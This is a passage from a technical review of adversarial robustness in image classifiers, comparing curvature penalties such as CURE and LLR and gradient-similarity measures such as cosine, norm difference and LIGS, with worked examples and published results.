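The effect of an L2 step of 1.5 depends on the pixel scale. The paper uses a 0-to-255 scale, where this step changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.027 brightness levels. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same step would change each value by almost seven levels, close to the attack limit of eight. Anyone reimplementing CURE should check which scale the code uses.

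Under 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255, CURE raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 0% to 36.3%, and that of a larger WideResNet to 41.4%. Published figures for adversarial training were 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively. With CURE, accuracy without an attack fell from about 95% to 81.2% for the ResNet-18 and 83.1% for the WideResNet. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CURE reached 28.4% under a limit of 12/255, compared with 33% for adversarial training.

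The paper also tests for gradient masking. Running PGD for 100 steps on the WideResNet lowered its robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%. Later tests mostly supported the paper's results. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, AutoAttack lowered the two CIFAR-10 results to 33.7% and 38.5%. A network from Mądry and colleagues lost a similar three points in the same evaluation, while several other defences lost more than 20.

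Qin and colleagues measured 37.6% accuracy for a published CURE network under their strongest attack, but 45.4% for one they trained themselves. They used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and credit most of the improvement in their reimplementations to a different learning-rate schedule. The difference of about eight points is larger than the gap between CURE and adversarial training in the original paper, so that gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two methods.

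CURE's speed advantage over adversarial training has held up less well. Computing its penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack, but updating the weights then requires differentiating through a gradient (double backpropagation), which is slow. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues, 2022) reports about 500 seconds per epoch for both CURE and three-step PGD adversarial training, compared with 100 for normal training.

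### The gap between the loss and its linear prediction

The local linearity measure of Qin and colleagues, introduced in the first section, compares losses instead of gradients. In symbols, with the maximum taken over the allowed perturbations δ, it is

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

The gap between the loss at x + δ and its linear approximation around x comes from changes in the gradient between the two points. It is therefore at most the length of δ times the average norm of the difference between the gradient at x and the gradients along the line to x + δ. Unlike a gradient difference, the gap is in units of loss, so it is easy to compare with the increase in loss needed to cause a mistake.

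In the same symbols, their bound on the change in loss is

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

For the toy classifier and an FGSM step of 0.2, the predicted rise is 0.30 and the largest gap is 0.16. The bound is therefore 0.46, which equals the actual rise in loss. About a third of that rise comes from curvature, even though both scores are linear.

Qin and colleagues first measured the gap during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, the gap was around 10 and robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. With four or more, the gap was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. The networks trained with one or two steps had learned to curve the loss so sharply that attacks with few steps failed.

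The local linearity regularizer (LLR) searches for the perturbation with the largest gap between the actual change in loss and the change the gradient predicts, then penalises both that gap and the size of the predicted change. The best CIFAR-10 network trained with LLR kept 52.8% accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255. The LLR paper's own adversarially trained network of the same design kept 49.8%, and its CURE network kept 45.5%.

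On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy under attack using two search steps, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training using thirty. LLR trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 Google TPU cores. Its accuracy advantage disappeared at 16/255, where every method scored below 8% and LLR had lower accuracy without an attack.

Penalising the gap alone gave 49.4% instead of 51.1% on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, and 41.3% instead of 47.0% on ImageNet. The gap alone works this well because cross-entropy is curved. A linear loss can be steep and still have no gap, but when a classifier is fairly confident in the correct class, cross-entropy curves along any perturbation that changes the scores much, so a small gap forces the slope to be small too. Qin and colleagues prove a version of this under a quadratic approximation, with a bound that weakens as the probability of the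 correct class falls.

LLR's CIFAR-10 model was the only one whose reported robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. The reported figure was 52.81%, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%. The claim about speed is less general. LLR used 10 to 15 search steps on CIFAR-10, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimate that it takes about as much computation as PGD training.

Later methods use the same idea without the search. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) measures the gap at a single FGSM point. In *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) identify double backpropagation as the main computational burden of earlier penalties and avoid it. Their linearity error, described in the previous section, interpolates between the losses of two noisy copies of the input, so it needs no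 input gradients.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports this error for three ImageNet models. It averaged 0.0036 after normal training, 0.000019 after training with a penalty on gradient length, and 0.000008 after adversarial training. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%, 51.6% and 56.2% respectively. Lower error went with higher robust accuracy, as expected, but the error's standard deviation across images was more than six times its mean for every model, so a few images dominate the averages. The gradient-length penalty also came close to adversarial training without directly penalizing curvature.

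### Normalised curvature

Robust networks tend to have small input gradients, and a function with small gradients tends to have small second derivatives simply because everything about it is smaller. A low gradient norm difference could therefore reflect scale instead of linearity. Srinivas and colleagues remove the scale by dividing:

C(x) = ‖H‖ / (‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + a small constant)

The norm of H is its spectral norm, the strongest curvature in any direction. Estimating it requires repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, and each product takes about as much compute as one or two more gradients. C has units of inverse brightness, and multiplying it by the length of a short step gives an approximate upper bound on the relative gradient difference. For the toy classifier, C is 2.37 and the step length is 0.2, so the approximate bound is 0.47, while the measured difference is 0.51. The strict bound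 is higher, at 1.19, because it uses the largest C anywhere and includes an exponential factor.

C also limits the gap between the loss and its linear prediction. The gap divided by the gradient's length is at most about half of C times the square of the step length. The paper omits the square, but the units agree only if the step length is squared.

Normalising makes C independent of the scale of the loss, but not of the scale of the scores. For a two-class classifier with linear scores, C equals the probability of the correct class times the length of the gradient of the score difference. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes C more than ten times as large at the toy image.

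Srinivas and colleagues found that gradient lengths and second derivatives were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while C differed by less than 15%. They left this unexplained, but the same toy formula suggests an explanation. Networks are usually far more confident on images they trained on. In the formula, the gradient and the second derivatives both shrink with the probability of the wrong class, and that factor cancels in C.

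To lower C, they built networks from layers with limited curvature. They replaced ReLU with a smooth function, penalised its sharpness during training, and limited how much the other layers can stretch their inputs. They compared several training methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. All the networks were 76% to 78% accurate without an attack. The last column gives their accuracy under PGD with an L2 limit of 0.2.

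| Training | Mean gradient length | Mean normalised curvature | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.7 | 271 | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 70 | 17.7% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient-length penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 45.0% |

Low-curvature layers cut normalised curvature to about a quarter but raised robust accuracy by less than two points. Their curvature was close to that of adversarial training (70 against 64), but their robust accuracy was 27 points lower. Gradient length explains the difference. Once the gradients were short, lower curvature raised robust accuracy from 38.1% to 42.7%.

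The CURE row complicates the argument that curvature drives robustness. CURE produced the same gradient length as the gradient-length penalty and nearly the same robust accuracy, but its normalised curvature was higher. At least in this experiment, much of CURE's benefit may have come from shrinking the gradients, which also shrinks the difference between them.

### Curvature measures in 2025 and 2026

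The main complaint about explicit penalties is still the computation they require. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) addresses gradient stability for a different purpose, to explain which pixels a prediction depends on. It favours controlling input curvature indirectly, through the dynamics of ordinary training. *SORA* lists CURE among the second-order methods that fall outside fast adversarial training.

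*The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) proposes a different scalar, the exponential rate at which a function's derivatives grow with repeated differentiation. For example, each differentiation of sin(5x) multiplies its amplitude by 5, so a function that varies faster has a higher rate. Penalising the rate gave flatter networks with better-calibrated probabilities at similar accuracy.

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) consider flatness with respect to the network's penultimate layer rather than the input pixels. They prove that this flatness implies robustness only close to an image. Staying robust farther away requires the loss to curve sharply as the input leaves the region where real data lie. In experiments across several architectures and datasets, they found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the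 network is confidently wrong.

The toy classifier behaves the same way. If an attack pushes its margin from 1.1 to −5, normalised curvature falls from 2.37 to 0.02. The loss looks almost perfectly linear at the attacked image, where the classifier assigns more than 99% probability to the wrong class.

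## Choosing between cosine and norm difference

The cosine and the gradient norm difference use the same two gradients, and one identity links them. Let g be the gradient at the image and g′ the gradient at its neighbour. Multiplying out the squared length of the difference gives

‖g′ − g‖² = ‖g′‖² + ‖g‖² − 2 g · g′

The dot product g · g′ equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine. Substituting this, then adding and subtracting 2‖g‖‖g′‖, gives

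‖g′ − g‖² = (‖g′‖ − ‖g‖)² + 2‖g‖‖g′‖(1 − cosine)

The first term on the right comes from the change in length and the second from the change in direction. The second term also depends on how long the gradients are. If both gradients become a hundred times as long, the same 10-degree turn produces a norm difference a hundred times as large.

### Two pairs that the measures rank oppositely

The gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and have lengths 5 and 10. Their cosine is 1 and their norm difference is 5, which comes entirely from the difference in length. The gradients (0.03, 0.04) and (0.04, −0.03) both have length 0.05 and are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Their squared norm difference is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005, so their norm difference is about 0.07.

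The long gradients are more similar by the cosine, since they point in the same direction and the short ones are at right angles. The norm difference reverses the ranking, because the short gradients are about 70 times closer together. Both rankings are reasonable. The loss is nearly flat where the gradients are short, so a small step in any direction changes it very little, which supports the norm difference. The cosine is relevant to an attack that keeps following the gradient from the original image. This attack gains nothing at the neighbour if the gradient there is at right angles to the attack's direction.

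If both gradients have length 1, the first term of the identity disappears and the squared difference is 2(1 − cosine). The cosine therefore carries the same information as the norm difference between the gradients after both are rescaled to length 1, so choosing between the two measures mostly means deciding whether to rescale first. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a difference of 0.28 between the rescaled gradients, and a cosine of 0.5 to a difference of 1.

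### Small steps

For a small step, the change in the gradient splits into a part Δ∥ along g and a part Δ⊥ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖g′ − g‖² = Δ∥² + ‖Δ⊥‖²

To first order, the part along g changes the gradient's length by that amount, and the perpendicular part doesn't change the length at all. The first term of the identity is therefore close to Δ∥², which leaves ‖Δ⊥‖² for the second. Since the two gradients have nearly the same length,

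1 − cosine ≈ ‖Δ⊥‖² / (2‖g‖²)

The cosine depends only on the part of the gradient's change that is perpendicular to the original gradient, relative to that gradient's length. The small-step formula in *SORA* is the same result, with the gradient's change written in terms of second derivatives.

Suppose the gradient is (10, 0). Changing it to (10.5, 0) or (10, 0.5) gives a norm difference of 0.5. The cosine stays at 1 after the change in length and falls to 0.99875 after the change in direction. The formula gives the same drop, 0.25/200 = 0.00125. Reporting the angle, here 2.9 degrees, makes such small differences easier to see.

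The cosine and the relative gradient difference would give much the same information if gradients changed in random directions, because in high dimensions such a change would be almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient. Real gradient changes are more structured. In the CURE experiments, the average absolute cosine between the gradient and the direction of strongest curvature was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it.

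If most of the gradient's change lies along that direction, the perpendicular part accounts for about 82% of the squared change in the normal network but only 19% in the fine-tuned one. For the same relative gradient difference, 1 − cosine would be about four times smaller after fine-tuning. These figures are rough because they come from squaring average cosines, but they suggest that adversarial training can raise LIGS partly by reducing the curvature and partly by turning it towards the gradient, where the cosine can't detect it.

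### What scale invariance gains and loses

Suppose a two-class classifier has a linear margin m that rises by 10 for each unit the input moves in one direction. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its input gradient has length 10/(1 + e^m). A step of 0.1 that raises the margin from 0 to 1 shortens the gradient from 5 to 2.69. The gradient's direction doesn't change, so the cosine is 1, while the norm difference is 2.31.

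A step of the same length that raises the margin from 5 to 6 reduces the gradient norm from 0.067 to 0.025. The norm difference is 0.042, about 55 times smaller than before, because the classifier is more confident there, even though the margin is the same linear function throughout. Cosine similarity is scale-invariant, so it avoids this effect, which helps when comparing networks that differ in confidence or the same network at different stages of training.

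The cosine doesn't measure steepness. It is 1 everywhere whether the margin's slope is 10 or 1,000, so LIGS gives both classifiers a perfect score. Yet at a margin of 1, an attacker has to move the input by 0.1 to reach the decision boundary when the slope is 10, and by only 0.001 when it is 1,000. The norm difference can distinguish the two classifiers, but only because cross-entropy curves more sharply when the scores are steeper, so it can't replace measuring the gradient's length.

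### Multiplying the scores by a constant

Multiplying every score by the same positive constant changes the classifier's confidence but not its predictions. The same perturbations still fool it, so a good measure of robustness would not change.

With two classes, rescaling the scores doesn't change the cosine. The loss gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong class, so rescaling changes only its length. With more classes, the loss gradient is minus the sum of the margin gradients for each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. Rescaling changes the relative weights, which can change the gradient's direction and therefore the cosine.

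In the three-class example from the section on computing LIGS, wrong class B has a probability of 0.3 at the image and 0.1 at the neighbour, and wrong class C has 0.1 at the image and 0.3 at the neighbour. The table gives the three measures for these two points when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

| Scores multiplied by | Cosine | Gradient norm difference | Relative gradient difference |
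|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.41 |

The classifiers in the table make the same predictions, and their linear scores differ only by a constant factor, but the cosine ranges from 0.87 to 0. Larger scores concentrate the mixture on the most likely wrong class, which is B at the image and C at the neighbour. Both measures fall when the factor increases from 2 to 10, but the drop in cosine suggests less stability and the drop in norm difference suggests more.

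This matters for LIGS because networks can differ in the scale of their scores for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as how long they trained. Benz and colleagues find that LIGS falls as normal training continues, which they interpret as growing reliance on non-robust features. Growing scores could cause part of the fall. To check this, one could rescale each network's scores to the same average confidence before computing the gradients, or use the gradient of the difference between two fixed scores, whose direction doesn't depend on the scale.

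### Very small gradients

Confident predictions have short loss gradients, which make the cosine unreliable. Suppose two gradients of length L truly point the same way, but numerical error adds an independent random vector of length e to each. In high dimensions, the errors are nearly at right angles to the gradients and to each other, so the measured cosine is about

L² / (L² + e²)

The cosine is 0.99 when the gradients are ten times as long as the errors, 0.5 when they are equally long, and 0.01 when the gradients are a tenth as long. The norm difference is about 1.4e in each case, where e is the length of each error. It stays small, but it does not show whether the true gradients agree.

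A small norm difference guarantees a high cosine only if neither gradient is too short. In *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021) develop an attack whose perturbations keep working when the image shifts, rotates or changes size. To save computation, they use the gradient at the original image in place of gradients at the transformed copies. They first bound the norm of the resulting error, but because their attack normalises its gradients, they also need a guarantee that the cosine is high.

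If the norm difference is at most D and both gradients have length at least c, their result is

cosine ≥ 1 − D² / (2c²)

This follows from the identity after dropping the change in length. For the short pair above, D² is 0.005 and c is 0.05, so the bound is 0, which is the actual cosine. With the same D and gradients of length 5 or more, the cosine is at least 0.9999. Xiang and colleagues argue that a positive minimum length exists as long as the gradients don't vanish, but in practice c must be well above D for the bound to be useful.

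Short gradients also affect averages over many images. Suppose nine images have the short pair of gradients and one has the long pair. LIGS is the average of nine zeros and a one, or 0.1. The average norm difference is 0.56, and 89% of it comes from the image with long gradients. LIGS therefore describes the typical image, while the average norm difference mainly describes images where the loss is steep, which are often ones the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about.

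Leaving out images with short loss gradients can exclude confident predictions that are easy to change. The loss gradient can be almost zero even where the margin is steep. In the example with slope 10, the loss gradient at a margin of 10 has length 0.00045, but the margin's gradient has length 10. Repeating the comparison with the margin's gradient, for a fixed wrong class, avoids most of the numerical problems and keeps these images in the average.

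### Small entries within a gradient

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares gradients from different models. It objects that the cosine treats every pixel as an active contributor, although gradients of robust classifiers have many entries close to zero. The paper therefore replaces each entry with its sign (1 or −1), or with 0 if its magnitude is below a threshold, and takes the cosine of the resulting maps. If either map contains only zeros, it sets the similarity to 0.

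The objection is only partly right, because the ordinary cosine already gives small entries little weight. Suppose a CIFAR-10 gradient has 100 entries of size 1 and 2,972 of size 0.05. The small entries make up 97% of the gradient's entries but only 7% of its squared length. The three-valued map would give every entry above the threshold equal weight. Its threshold of 0.00001 is also absolute, so shrinking the whole gradient can set entries to zero, which brings back the scale dependence that the cosine avoids.

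Cosine gives small gradient entries little weight, which is a problem for L-infinity attacks. Suppose every small entry changes sign between the image and its neighbour while the large entries stay the same. The cosine is still 0.86, but an FGSM step moves every pixel equally far, so the effect of each entry on the loss depends on its absolute value. The small entries' absolute values sum to 149 and the large ones' to 100, so continuing in the original FGSM direction from the neighbour would lower the loss.

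This is an extreme example, but both the cosine and the norm difference use Euclidean length, which suits L2 attacks better. A measure suited to FGSM is

sign(g) · g′ / ‖g′‖₁

where ‖g′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g′. It gives the slope of the loss at the neighbour along the original FGSM direction, as a fraction of the steepest slope available to an L-infinity attack there. It is 1 when all the signs agree and −0.20 in this example. It takes no extra gradients to compute.

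### The relative difference as a compromise

The relative gradient difference, r, depends on both direction and length but not on the overall scale of the loss. Let ρ be the length of g′ divided by the length of g. Dividing the identity by ‖g‖² gives

r² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − cosine)

The relative difference r is 1 for the long pair of gradients, because the length doubles, and 1.41 for the short pair, because the direction turns by 90 degrees. The short gradients are less alike by both r and the cosine, but only r reflects the change in length of the long pair.

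The relative difference r = ‖g′ − g‖/‖g‖ also guarantees a minimum cosine, without requiring a minimum gradient length. The vector g′ lies within a ball of radius r‖g‖ around the tip of g. If r is less than 1, the angle between g and g′ is largest when the line from the origin along g′ just touches the ball. The sine of that angle is r, so the cosine is at least √(1 − r²). A relative difference of 0.1 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.995, and one of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.87. There is no guarantee once r reaches 1, because g′ may then be zero or point the opposite way.

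The reverse inference, from cosine to r, is weaker. A cosine of 0.87 means that r is at least about 0.5, but r has no upper limit because g′ can be any length. A high LIGS alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the gradient is nearly constant.

The value of r depends on which gradient comes first. For the long pair, starting from (6, 8) gives 0.5 instead of 1. Dividing the norm difference by the sum of the two lengths gives a value between 0 and 1 that is the same in either order. This value is 0.33 for the long pair and 0.71 for the short pair. When both gradients are close to zero, this version is as sensitive to numerical error as the cosine.

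### A comparison in adversarial training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the cosine and the norm difference as penalties in adversarial training. Their method, GradAlign, prevents catastrophic overfitting in FGSM adversarial training by adding a multiple of 1 − cosine to the loss. In an appendix, they replace this penalty with the squared length of the gradient or with CURE's squared norm difference. They train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds for each method and tune the strengths of the two alternative penalties by grid search. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under PGD.

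| Penalty added to FGSM training | No attack, trained at 8/255 | PGD at 8/255 | No attack, trained at 16/255 | PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 77.5% | 46.7% | 56.4% | 13.6% |
| CURE | 80.2% | 47.3% | 62.4% | 25.4% |
| GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |

FGSM training without a penalty ended with a robust accuracy of about 0% at both sizes. At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse, and CURE and GradAlign differed by only 0.3 points. At 16/255, the gradient-length penalty was unstable, with a standard deviation of 11 points between seeds. GradAlign was 3.5 points more robust than CURE, much more than the variation between seeds, which was under one point for both.

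Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that GradAlign does better than CURE because it depends only on the gradients' directions. Comparing the two penalties is a reasonable test of this idea, since 1 − cosine is half the squared norm difference between the gradients after they are rescaled to unit length. The penalties also use different neighbouring points, a random point for GradAlign and the FGSM point for CURE, but using the FGSM point in GradAlign made no substantial difference.

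This explanation is a conjecture, however. At 16/255, CURE's accuracy without an attack was 3.9 points higher, so the results may partly reflect different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy without an attack would test the explanation better.

The cosine penalty is easier to tune because it has no units. At 16/255, GradAlign came close to its best result with any strength from 0.25 to 4. The best strength for CURE was 700 at 8/255 and 20,000 at 16/255. A norm-based penalty has to be retuned whenever the typical gradient length changes, including when the pixel scale changes.

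The ranking was different without adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that GradAlign on its own did not significantly improve robustness, whereas CURE on its own did in the paper that introduced it. This is consistent with the example of classifiers with slopes of 10 and 1,000, which have the same cosine despite their different gradient lengths. Unlike penalising 1 − cosine, penalising the norm difference also pushes training towards shorter gradients, so a small perturbation raises the loss less.

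Benz and colleagues report a large gain in robust accuracy when they use LIGS as a training penalty. They tested against an L2 attack of size 0.25, which is much weaker than an L-infinity attack of 8/255, so the two results may both be right. Neither paper tests its penalty alone under the other's attack.

### A comparison for stable explanations

*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong et al., 2023) compares the measures for a different purpose. A saliency map uses the input gradient, or something closely related, to show which pixels a prediction depends on. An attacker can change an image slightly so that the prediction stays the same but the map highlights something else. Software normalises a saliency map before displaying it, so the map's overall scale doesn't matter.

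Earlier defences penalised the norm difference or the size of the second derivatives. Joo and colleagues prove that multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant multiplies the norm difference by the same constant but doesn't change the normalised map. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the scores without making the map any more stable. They show this kind of failure in a small two-class network. A penalty that favours less confident predictions reduced the norm difference between gradients at two nearby points, mainly by making the gradients shorter, but the cosine between them was very low.

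Their own measure, ½(1 − cosine), doesn't change when the scores are multiplied by a constant, even with many classes, because it uses the gradient of the correct class's score instead of the gradient of the loss. LIGS uses the gradient of the loss, so it doesn't have this property when there are more than two classes.

They also prove an upper bound on their measure. Apart from terms that shrink with the square of the step, it is

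step length × ‖H‖ / ‖g′‖

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Reducing the second derivatives may not help, because the ratio in the bound stays the same if the gradient shrinks in the same proportion. The bound is loose for small steps because it is proportional to the step size, while the actual value is proportional to the square of the step size. When the bound is 0.1, the small-step formula gives a value of at most about 0.0025.

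Joo and colleagues use both the cosine and the norm difference in their training penalty, with one random neighbour per training step. They don't recommend the cosine alone because it doesn't control the gradient's length. A gradient could keep its direction throughout the training neighbourhood while shrinking towards zero at the edge, then reverse just outside.

They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The first test measures the average cosine between saliency maps at an image and at random neighbours. For a plain gradient map, this is gradient alignment computed from the class score. The second test uses a map that an attacker has manipulated. It restores pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-ranked in that map, and averages the correct class's probability as pixels are restored. A higher score means that useful pixels still rank high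 in the manipulated map. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps.

| Training | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Pixel test, CIFAR-10 | Cosine, ImageNet subset | Pixel test, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.724 | 31.7 | 0.790 | 29.8 |
| Penalty on second derivatives | 0.864 | 38.3 | 0.830 | 33.6 |
| Norm difference | 0.908 | 43.3 | 0.913 | 35.4 |
| Norm difference and cosine | 0.931 | 48.9 | 0.942 | 37.0 |

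The combined penalty did best on every test in the table and lowered classification accuracy by only one point on each dataset. But the norm difference alone produced most of the improvement, including about 90% of the gain in cosine on CIFAR-10. So training mostly aligned the gradients here, although it can reduce the norm difference just by shrinking them. The classification loss probably discouraged shrinking, since reducing all the scores makes correct predictions less confident, which raises that loss.

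The cosine column somewhat favours the combined method, because its training objective included the cosine and Joo and colleagues chose the penalty strengths that gave the highest cosine. The pixel test is a fairer comparison, and adding the cosine improved the result by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. The comparison has no row for the cosine alone, so it can't show which penalty works better on its own.

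With a very strong cosine penalty, the saliency maps highlighted edges regardless of the input. Their similarity under noise was very high, but they did badly on the pixel test. A gradient that hardly responds to the image can have a very high cosine similarity and still be useless as an explanation.

### The missing justification for LIGS

Benz and colleagues say that measures other than LIGS might also be appropriate, and refer readers to the supplement for additional justification of the cosine. The ICCV supplement gives the settings for LIGS, but neither it nor the appendices of the 2020 version compare the cosine with the norm difference. The supplement also plots L2 changes in gradients, but these describe how smoothly training proceeds, not how the input gradient changes near an image.

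Scale invariance would be a reasonable justification for using the cosine, since Benz and colleagues want to separate robustness from accuracy. Confidence usually rises with accuracy during training and changes the length of the loss gradient, so a norm difference would mix robustness with accuracy. The cosine separates them better because it ignores length. The separation is still incomplete, since the relative weights of the wrong classes in the loss gradient also depend on confidence.

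The main comparison is between networks with and without batch normalisation. Computing the relative gradient difference and the cosine between gradients of a fixed score difference for the same networks would show whether their ranking depends on the measure. Both calculations take little compute, and the relative difference uses only the gradients already computed for LIGS.

### Which measure to use

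| Purpose | Measure | Reason or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an L2 gradient step keeps pointing in a useful direction | Cosine | The direction of the step doesn't depend on the gradient's length |
| Checking the same for FGSM | Cosine and sign(g) · g′ / ‖g′‖₁ | Many small entries can change sign while the cosine stays high |
| Comparing networks with different confidence | Cosine of a fixed score difference | The cosine of the loss gradient can change with the scale of the scores |
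| Estimating curvature | Norm difference divided by step length | The result depends on the pixel scale and the step length |
| Bounding the error of a linear prediction of the loss | Largest norm difference along the step | Multiplying it by the step length gives a bound in units of loss |
| Testing whether the gradient is nearly constant | Relative gradient difference | It includes changes in both length and direction |
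| Preventing catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training | Cosine | GradAlign did better than CURE at 16/255 and about as well at 8/255 |
| Training for robustness without attacked images | Norm difference | It also favours shorter gradients, while GradAlign alone gave no significant gain |
| Training for stable saliency maps | Norm difference and cosine | A strong cosine penalty can produce maps that ignore the image |
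| Analysing images with very short loss gradients | Gradient of a fixed score difference | The cosine of the loss gradient may be mostly numerical error |

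## How well gradient similarity tracks robust accuracy

Gradient similarity separates most adversarially trained networks from normally trained ones, but it ranks networks within either group much less reliably. The main supporting evidence comes from the experiments of Benz and colleagues, who introduced LIGS and found that networks with lower LIGS also had lower robust accuracy. Later measurements on other networks include clear exceptions.

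### Features, usefulness and robustness

Benz and colleagues wanted to explain why batch normalisation makes classifiers easier to attack. The layer subtracts the mean from each unit's values, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, as Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues explain in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). If a unit's values for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the first two steps turn them into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

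In evaluation mode, batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and standard deviation, so the weights of the preceding layer could usually apply the same transformation. It therefore affects LIGS and robust accuracy mainly by changing which weights the network learns.

Benz and colleagues describe those weights in terms of features, using definitions from Ilyas and colleagues. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes every image, within the allowed limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible.

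Suppose y × f averages 1.0 for one feature and 0.1 for another, and an attacker can lower either by 0.2. The first still averages 0.8 under attack, so it is robust. The second falls to −0.1, so it is useful on ordinary images but non-robust.

The framework treats a network as a set of features with two separate properties, usefulness and robustness. Usefulness is roughly the number of useful features, and Benz and colleagues measure it by clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack. Robustness is roughly the ratio of robust to non-robust features, and they measure it by LIGS. Robust accuracy depends on both properties, so it can be low because the network has learned few useful features or because it relies mostly on non-robust ones.

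### Networks with and without normalisation

Benz and colleagues compared nine pairs of networks, with and without batch normalisation, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under 20 steps of PGD with an L2 limit of 0.25, batch normalisation lowered robust accuracy by 5.4 to 20.1 percentage points, while it raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. A ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 had the largest drop in robust accuracy. They also report results for three other kinds of normalisation, which compute means and standard deviations within a single image instead of across a batch.

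| Normalisation in the ResNet50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 PGD at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.15% | 29.24% |
| Batch | 95.60% | 9.15% |
| Instance | 93.40% | 10.80% |
| Layer | 90.37% | 7.24% |
| Group | 92.61% | 6.43% |

The network with group normalisation gives the most useful comparison, because its clean accuracy is within half a point of the unnormalised network's but its robust accuracy is 23 points lower. Clean accuracy can't explain that gap, so there is a difference that a separate measure of robustness could detect.

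The gap in robust accuracy between networks with and without batch normalisation depends on the attack. Benz and colleagues also ran PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is based on the margin instead of cross-entropy. Robust accuracy fell to 17.09% for the unnormalised ResNet50 and 8.72% for the batch-normalised one, which narrowed the gap from 20 points to about 8. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower figures are the better estimates. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the same change of loss widened the gap from 5 points to 10. Batch normalisation lowered robust accuracy in all nine pairs under both losses, and also under an L-infinity limit of 1/255.

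Galloway and colleagues had already found the same effect independently. On SVHN, batch normalisation raised the clean accuracy of an eight-layer VGG by 1.86 ± 0.05 points (± standard error over five runs). It lowered accuracy by 17 ± 1 points under L-infinity PGD, 20 ± 1 points under L2 PGD and 5.5 ± 0.6 points under random noise. Random noise doesn't use gradients, so an attack misled by bad gradients can't explain the drop under noise. On ImageNet, batch normalisation sometimes improved accuracy under noise but always reduced it under PGD.

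### LIGS during training

Benz and colleagues publish nearly all their LIGS values as curves, with no table that pairs LIGS with robust accuracy. Their experiments therefore show the order of the networks and the direction of change, but give no correlation coefficient. The robust accuracies in these plots come from only ten PGD steps on 1,000 images.

When a ResNet18 is trained normally on CIFAR-10, LIGS falls as clean accuracy rises. The network with batch normalisation has much lower LIGS than the one without it, and lower robust accuracy. Instance, layer and group normalisation lower LIGS too, and the same holds on ImageNet. Benz and colleagues interpret the decline during training as a sign that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later.

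LIGS stays close to 1 throughout adversarial training, with or without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation does not affect robust accuracy in this setting either, which is consistent with the two measures moving together. However, robust accuracy still changes during adversarial training, following clean accuracy, while LIGS barely changes. Once LIGS is near 1, it therefore gives almost no information about how robust the network has become.

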